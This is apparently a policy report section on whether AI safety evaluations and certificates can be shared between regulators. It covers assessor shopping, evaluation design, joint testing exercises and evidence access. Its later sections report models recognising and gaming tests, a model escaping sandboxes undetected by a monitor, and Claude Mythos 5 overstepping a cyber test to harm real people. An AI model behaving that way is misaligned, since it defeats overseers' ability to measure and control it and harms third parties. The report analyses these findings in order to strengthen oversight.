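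United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* goes further, proposing that countries recognise certificates based on international standards and that developers keep "governance passports", which are auditable records of how they trained, tested and monitored a model. The records would be useful to any regulator, but the certificates would be much less useful until someone writes standards for the models themselves.

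### What governments have agreed on AI

In September 2026, the British technology industry group techUK proposed closer cooperation with the EU in *Towards a UK–EU Partnership for a New Age* (2026). *Separate UK, EU tech sovereignty pushes risk fragmentation, lobby group says* (MLex, 2026) reports that techUK called for mutual recognition agreements and an "AI assurance partnership" between Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office. *UK diplomats back closer EU AI ties, urge more European computing power* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the group wants each side to recognise comparable AI requirements. British diplomats at the launch said their government remained committed to deeper cooperation on AI, but that is not a commitment to mutual recognition.

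The existing trade agreement does not go that far either. It includes commitments on data flows, digital trade and regular talks about cybersecurity, and confirms each side's right to regulate (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The two sides are due to review the agreement in 2026. A British parliamentary committee has recommended seeking recognition of conformity assessments where both sides would benefit, according to SCL's *Business and Trade Committee issues report on strengthening UK-EU relations*. But negotiations have generally been slow, and by mid-2026 the two sides had settled only one of the six main commitments in their 2025 plan to improve relations, the one on student exchanges.

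Recognising comparable requirements would be difficult because Britain does not appear to have a general AI law for the EU to compare with its own. Recognising British certificates would also be premature. In June 2026, techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) announced a consortium to professionalise AI assessment in Britain. The consortium's first-year tasks include writing a voluntary code of ethics and describing the skills assessors need. The proposed partnership is the more realistic part of techUK's plan, since two public bodies can exchange test results without having to accept each other's conclusions.

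Other governments have mostly agreed to cooperate on methods. In 2023 Singapore and the United States published a comparison of Singapore's AI testing framework with NIST's voluntary guidance on AI risk. A company can use it to avoid writing the same document twice, but it does not oblige either government to accept the other's findings. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore made an even weaker commitment in a 2020 digital trade agreement, promising to "endeavour" to promote AI governance frameworks. As of early December 2026, the EU does not appear to have concluded an agreement under Article 39, and its 1998 agreement with the United States has no annex on AI.

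*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference, examined 24 countries' preparations. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements on an indicator that combined recognition of certificates with dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. Because the indicator combines all three, it doesn't show how many countries had arrangements for recognition alone, though probably very few did for AI. The report recommends starting with shared methods and joint evaluations and only gradually exploring recognition of results.

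### Finding the easiest assessor

Companies would benefit from fewer duplicate checks. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, point out that firms do not know which standards to follow or which outside checkers to hire. They argue that more consistent rules would help new companies enter markets and stop multinationals from choosing the most convenient regulator.

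Recognition without consistent supervision could make it easier for developers to shop for a lenient assessor. Suppose 20 recognised assessors each have a 5% chance of wrongly approving a particular dangerous system, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that could try all of them would have a 64% chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.95^20). Real assessors often miss the same flaws, which would lower the figure, but a developer that already knows which assessor is lenient needs only one attempt.

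This happened with medical devices inside the EU, where a certificate from any notified body gives access to the whole market. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the same flaws as a real one that had been recalled by its maker. They found assessors who seemed willing to approve it. The EU later tightened its supervision of these bodies. The AI Act makes applicants declare that they have not filed the same application with another notified body, which should stop them from trying several at once. A register of refusals that every assessor could see would also make it harder to try one after another.

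The *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) from TACD, a network of European and American consumer groups, objected more broadly that recognition weakens public oversight by handing a regulator's duties to private organisations in another country. It also warned that such agreements tie two regulatory systems together and make it harder for either to improve its rules.

The EU–US agreement partly addresses this concern by letting each side choose its own level of protection and remove dangerous products. But the warning about new rules has some basis. If one side adds an assessment requirement and does not recognise the other's assessors for it, the other side can suspend its own obligations once its exporters lose market access. A regulator might hesitate to add a useful test if it expected that response. This is a bigger problem for AI than for radios, because AI regulators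 will have to update their tests much more often.

### Local values and small countries

Foreign certificates pose a limited threat to local values because the foreign assessor applies the importing country's rules. A laboratory in Munich, for example, can test a plug against American standards even where German standards differ. China could in theory let a European assessor run its security test for chatbots. But reviewers in that test have to judge whether political answers are acceptable, and China is unlikely to trust a foreigner with that judgement. European authorities might be similarly reluctant to let an assessor in Beijing decide whether a system respects fundamental rights.

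Governments could accept each other's test data more easily than each other's approvals. Suppose a British evaluator measures how much a model helps people carry out cyberattacks. The AI Office could accept the scores and transcripts as sound evidence and still find the risk too high, as the EU did with atrazine, while Britain could allow the model based on the same evidence. This would avoid much of the duplicate testing without letting one government decide for the other. It would require agreed test methods, which chemical regulators spent decades developing, and it would not help with rules about what a model may say.

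Small countries probably have the most to gain, because few of them can afford a team that tests frontier models. United Nations University argues that international standards would let them govern AI without building complex institutions. A small country could also accept another's tests without a formal agreement, but the foreign evaluators may never have tested the model in its languages, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Khmer. The country could therefore rely on foreign tests for general dangers and spend its own budget on testing local languages and uses.

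Small countries find it harder to get two-way agreements because they have less to offer in return. The EU's main agreements on conformity assessment are with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States, all rich countries. Even a rich partner can lose access. Switzerland's agreement covers about twenty sectors, according to the OECD. The Swiss stock exchange had already lost EU equivalence over talks on a wider treaty, and when Switzerland left those talks in May 2021, the EU did not update the agreement's chapter on medical devices. Swiss manufacturers lost their easy access to the EU market, although their devices were no less safe than before.

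## Whether one safety evaluation can serve several regulators

The AI Office could accept a British test result without accepting Britain's opinion of the model, but it would first need to know how the evaluators got that result. Evaluations involve many choices with no single right answer, so two competent teams can test the same model and report very different scores.

### One test from design to report

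Suppose the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests how well a new model can break into computer networks. It hides a piece of data in each of 100 simulated networks and counts how often the model retrieves it. The EU AI Office wants to use the result instead of running its own test.

UK AISI first has to decide which version of a model to test. Developers often change a model between early testing and release. After release, a hosting company may save money by storing the weights less precisely or limiting how much text the model can read at once, and either change can affect what the model can do. In its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, therefore asks evaluators to record the model's host as well as its version.

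Evaluators then choose whether to leave the safeguards on. With safeguards, the model may refuse to attack anything and score close to zero, which shows roughly what an ordinary user could get from it. Without them, the test shows what the model could do for someone who had stolen the weights or bypassed the safeguards. A regulator worried about theft would learn little from a test with the safeguards on.

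UK AISI then tries to get the best performance it can from the model, which evaluators call elicitation. It writes instructions, supplies hacking tools, and sets limits on computation and the number of attempts. A poor setup can make a dangerous model look harmless, and the number of attempts alone can change the score substantially. A model with a 20% chance of solving each task on a single attempt will score about 20% if it gets one attempt per task. If it gets five independent attempts and only one has to succeed, it will score about 67% (1 − 0.8^5).

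Evaluators who keep adjusting the setup may end up tailoring it to the test. NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for these adjustments and keeping the rest unseen for the final score.

Scoring is simple in this example, because a computer can check whether the model found the data. For longer answers, evaluators often use a second AI model as a judge, which may be more lenient than a person. Models also sometimes cheat, for example by finding the answer online, so someone has to read the records of the test. Finally, UK AISI has to decide what score would be worrying.

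| Choice | How it can change the result | What a second regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and host | Updates and cheaper hosting change what the model can do | The version on sale in its own market |
| Safeguards | Refusals can hide an ability | The setting that fits its own question, or results for both |
| Instructions and tools | A weak setup lowers the score | A full record |
| Computation and attempts | Larger budgets usually raise the score | A full record, preferably with scores at several budgets |
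| Tasks | A model may have seen leaked tasks in training | The same version of the tasks, and evidence that they have not leaked |
| Language | Skills and refusals differ between languages | Results in the languages its people use |
| Scoring | Judges differ in strictness | The same criteria and judge, checked against people |
| Threshold for concern | The score stays the same but its meaning changes | Nothing, because it can set its own |

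According to NAAIMES, evaluators who want to compare results should always judge the outputs in the same way. They may have good reason to vary how the model produces those outputs, because instructions that work well for one model may work badly for another. A second regulator can therefore accept different instructions and budgets if the report records them, but it needs the same model version, safeguards, tasks and scoring, because changing any of these could mean that the test measured something different.

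The guide covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out the tests that regulators of frontier models need most: attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. It also leaves out agents, such as the model in our example, although many of its recommendations apply to them.

### What the joint exercises found

The network behind the guide has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on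 AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

China and California are not members, although California's frontier AI law would create much of the American demand for shared results. Most members take part through institutes that cannot order a developer to do anything, with the EU's AI Office as the main exception.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, it tested one model on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, to see how differences in method affected the results. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

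The third and apparently latest exercise, from July 2025, tested agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes its two parts. Singapore led the first, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information and used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Two models acted as agents, and two others judged whether they had behaved safely. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea translated the material, and people in the participating countries checked those judgments in their own languages.

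The agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tests, slightly more than in the other languages overall, though English results were worse in some cases. The better agent reached about 57% in its best language and the other about 35%. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, the highest pass rate was about 99%. The models and topics were different, so the drop does not prove that agents are that much less safe.

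The judges were a bigger problem for anyone who wants to reuse such results. One disagreed with the human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and both were too lenient in most languages. If human reviewers would fail 60 of 100 runs and a judge missed 15 of those failures, the reported pass rate would be 55% instead of 40%. If France and Japan used different judges, a 15-point gap between their results might come entirely from the judges rather than the models.

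Britain led the second part, on cybersecurity. UK AISI, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open-weight models on two public sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and Intercode. They all began with the same settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Each then changed different settings to see how the results changed.

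As the institutes raised the temperature, which makes outputs more random, one model's accuracy fell while the other's hardly changed. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, because one model gave up early and the other used the additional tokens badly. This finding may already be out of date, since NAAIMES points to other UK AISI research in which larger token budgets raised success rates on cyber tasks. The models also ran into software bugs in the test environment in 13–40% of the tasks they failed. A regulator that saw only the scores could have mistaken some of these bugs for a lack of ability.

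The published summary does not give the three institutes' separate scores. Even if the scores matched exactly, they would show only that different teams can repeat the same test, because the institutes agreed on the tasks and settings in advance. Three governments working separately might have chosen quite different ones.

### Common forms for evaluators and results

Several proposals aim to give a second regulator the information it needs without requiring everyone to use the same test. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, suggests that each evaluation come with a standard summary of the model version, the evaluators' access, elicitation methods, statistical tests and kinds of harm covered. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide whether the evaluation met its own standard before paying for another one. Christoph would keep different testing methods, because one may find risks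 that another misses.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have proposed an EU task force on evaluation standards, which would aim for evaluations with four qualities. An evaluation has internal validity if its result follows from the test, external validity if the result holds in realistic use, reproducibility if another team can get the same result, and portability if other organisations can use it. NAAIMES notes that the EU's Code of Practice already requires the first three, so the task force would mainly add portability.

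The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, has written a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, access and openness. If an evaluation met it, the AI Office could be more confident that the developer had not chosen a friendly evaluator and shown it only a few harmless features. But an independent evaluator with full access can still choose a bad test, and so can an accredited one.

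A safety case is a structured argument, supported by test results and other evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power have long used them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes reusable templates that separate claims, arguments and evidence. In our example, the evidence might be that the model broke into 30 of the 100 simulated networks. The developer might claim that the model gives criminals no important new help, and argue that real networks are much better defended than the simulated ones.

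With that layout, the AI Office could accept the evidence but reject the argument, perhaps because many European hospitals have worse defences than the simulation. A common template would also expose differences in wording. Lee and colleagues point out that two teams may mean quite different things by a "robustness claim". They also note that a company may build a system on another company's model, which can change without notice. A safety case used in several countries would therefore need an expiry date or a rule about updates.

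The OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process is broader and less technical. The process is a G7 initiative that produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. Since February 2025, developers have been able to answer a common set of questions about how they follow the code, including how they identify risks, manage security and govern themselves. The OECD publishes their answers, which makes companies' policies easier to compare, but a developer can answer the questions without giving any test scores or the settings used to produce them. The framework would help a regulator decide what to ask for next, but it could not replace an evaluation report.

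### Who may see the evidence

A good form is of little use if the second regulator cannot check its contents. The two governments with the most experience of testing frontier models depend on developers' cooperation. CAISI, the US Commerce Department centre that tested the DeepSeek models, works through voluntary agreements. Its predecessor signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They provide access to major new models before and after release, but give other regulators no right to the results.

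UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model either, but developers have given it deep access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards disabled. In 9 of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations as a result. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. A country that relied entirely on British cyber tests would have had no new results from the highest-risk evaluations during the pause.

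The AI Office has legal powers, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) says that most leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and that the EU urgently needs some of this expertise within its borders. The Commission plans to support a European evaluation capacity in 2027, which must cover cybersecurity, and to propose criteria for outside evaluators under the Code.

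The plan also assigns some testing to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They will run a platform where organisations can try out AI for cyber defence, but they will not use it to check compliance with the AI Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, reports that the two bodies are already testing Chinese models alongside American and European ones. They can test open-weight models without asking the developers.

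The EU AI Office may receive British results from developers. According to the Commission, the Code requires signatories to send the Office any available reports from external evaluations along with their own report on the model. A developer that receives a report from UK AISI might therefore have to pass it on, unless a duty of confidentiality prevents this.

Confidentiality is often justified. Canada's AI institute has argued for openness about a test's purpose and method while still allowing "selective disclosure" of sensitive details, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators might withhold questions about biological weapons, or the trick that got a model to ignore its safeguards, because criminals could use them. Publishing a test can also ruin it, since the questions may end up in the next model's training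 data and raise that model's score.

A second regulator is therefore often least likely to see the evidence it most needs to check. The first evaluator could let foreign officials read the full records on its premises. A regulator could also send its own secret tasks for the first evaluator to run alongside the others, which would test the evaluator as well as the model. Neither arrangement is likely between governments that distrust each other, and classified questions about nuclear weapons might stay secret even between allies.

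Bilateral agreements may make it easier for one evaluation to serve several regulators. In May 2026, UK AISI announced that it would share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and a joint statement with Germany followed in June. But sharing findings is a much smaller commitment than handing over full test records.

The AI Office is still working out what evaluators may disclose. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The call's questions include when a developer may remove material from a report, and whether the report should say if the missing material affects its conclusions. Without such a statement, a regulator abroad could not tell a harmless deletion from one that hid the main problem.

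### Models that recognise a test

Even with the full records of an evaluation, a second regulator may not know how the model behaves with real customers, because many models can now detect that they are probably being tested, and some then behave differently. This affects any evaluation, but it matters more to a regulator that cannot easily run another one.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, concludes from pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), includes the main figures. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered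 whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

Evaluators know this because models usually write out their reasoning before they act, but that evidence is also becoming less reliable. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

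Records of a model's actions may not be enough either. In another experiment, UK AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of its runs in which the model refused to try, and the developer's safeguards were off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, a foreign regulator that received only a list of actions could easily miss what the original monitor missed.

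A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure does not mean that 96% of the results are worthless. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a different measure that Anthropic used. Investigators looked at signals inside Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and judged whether its awareness of a test had influenced a real choice. They judged that it had in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

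Models sometimes behave less safely in tests than in real use, the opposite of what people fear. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI compared six models' safety decisions in tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or a false one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, similarly argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

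Evaluators also disagree about what a good result means. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI differ on why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. One points to better training and the other to the models' awareness of being tested. If the developer and the testing institute disagree, a regulator in a third country is unlikely to be able to tell from the report which explanation is right.

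Bad results are easier to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe nothing is real.

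The same asymmetry applies to tests of ability. A model that breaks into a network without cheating has shown that it can, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the evaluators may have set it up badly, or it may have deliberately performed below its ability. A second regulator can therefore rely more safely on a foreign finding that a model has a dangerous ability than on a finding that it doesn't.

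A model's awareness that it might be in a test can greatly weaken a reassuring result. Suppose an institute sees no dangerous behaviour in 1,000 independent runs. It can then be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. But suppose the model considers that it might be in a test in 96% of those runs and, in the worst case, always behaves well when it does. Only the other 40 runs then show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and with the same confidence they can rule out only rates above about 7%. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that real models are not this consistent, but a regulator that sees only "no failures in 1,000 runs" cannot tell how close the model is to the worst case.

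At a minimum, a second regulator should ask how often the model mentioned a test, what it thought the test was for, and whether its behaviour differed in those runs. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report any awareness of testing that a model expresses, but warns that a model may notice a test without mentioning it. The regulator could also run a few tests of its own in a different style. A model may recognise one institute's scenarios and miss another's, so some duplication between countries is worthwhile. Records of incidents and real use would provide another check that does not depend on fooling the model.

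Awareness of being tested is no longer mainly a problem with American models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

### One score and different limits

Regulators who trust the same result may still reach different decisions. In a hypothetical example, an institute finds that a model breaks into 30 of 100 simulated networks, and three regulators accept this score of 30%. With 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 21% and 39%.

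| Regulator | Rule for requiring extra safeguards | Decision after 100 tasks (range 21–39%) | Decision after 400 tasks (range 26–34%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | The top of the range is above 35% | Extra safeguards | No extra safeguards |
| South | The score itself is above 35% | No extra safeguards | No extra safeguards |
| West | The score itself is above 20% | Extra safeguards | Extra safeguards |

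North and South have the same limit but disagree about who should bear the uncertainty. If the institute runs 400 tasks and the score is still 30%, the range of uncertainty narrows enough for them to agree. More testing won't bring West into agreement because it has a stricter limit, perhaps because its hospitals use old software or its voters are less willing to accept the risk. All three can still share the cost of the test, and the developer can add safeguards for West's users or for everyone.

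Measurement and judgement are harder to separate in practice, because whoever designs a test also decides what to look for. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without telling developers how to make them. Government institutes make the same kinds of choice. For example, an American evaluation might leave out large-scale manipulation, and the AI Office would then have to test for it separately.
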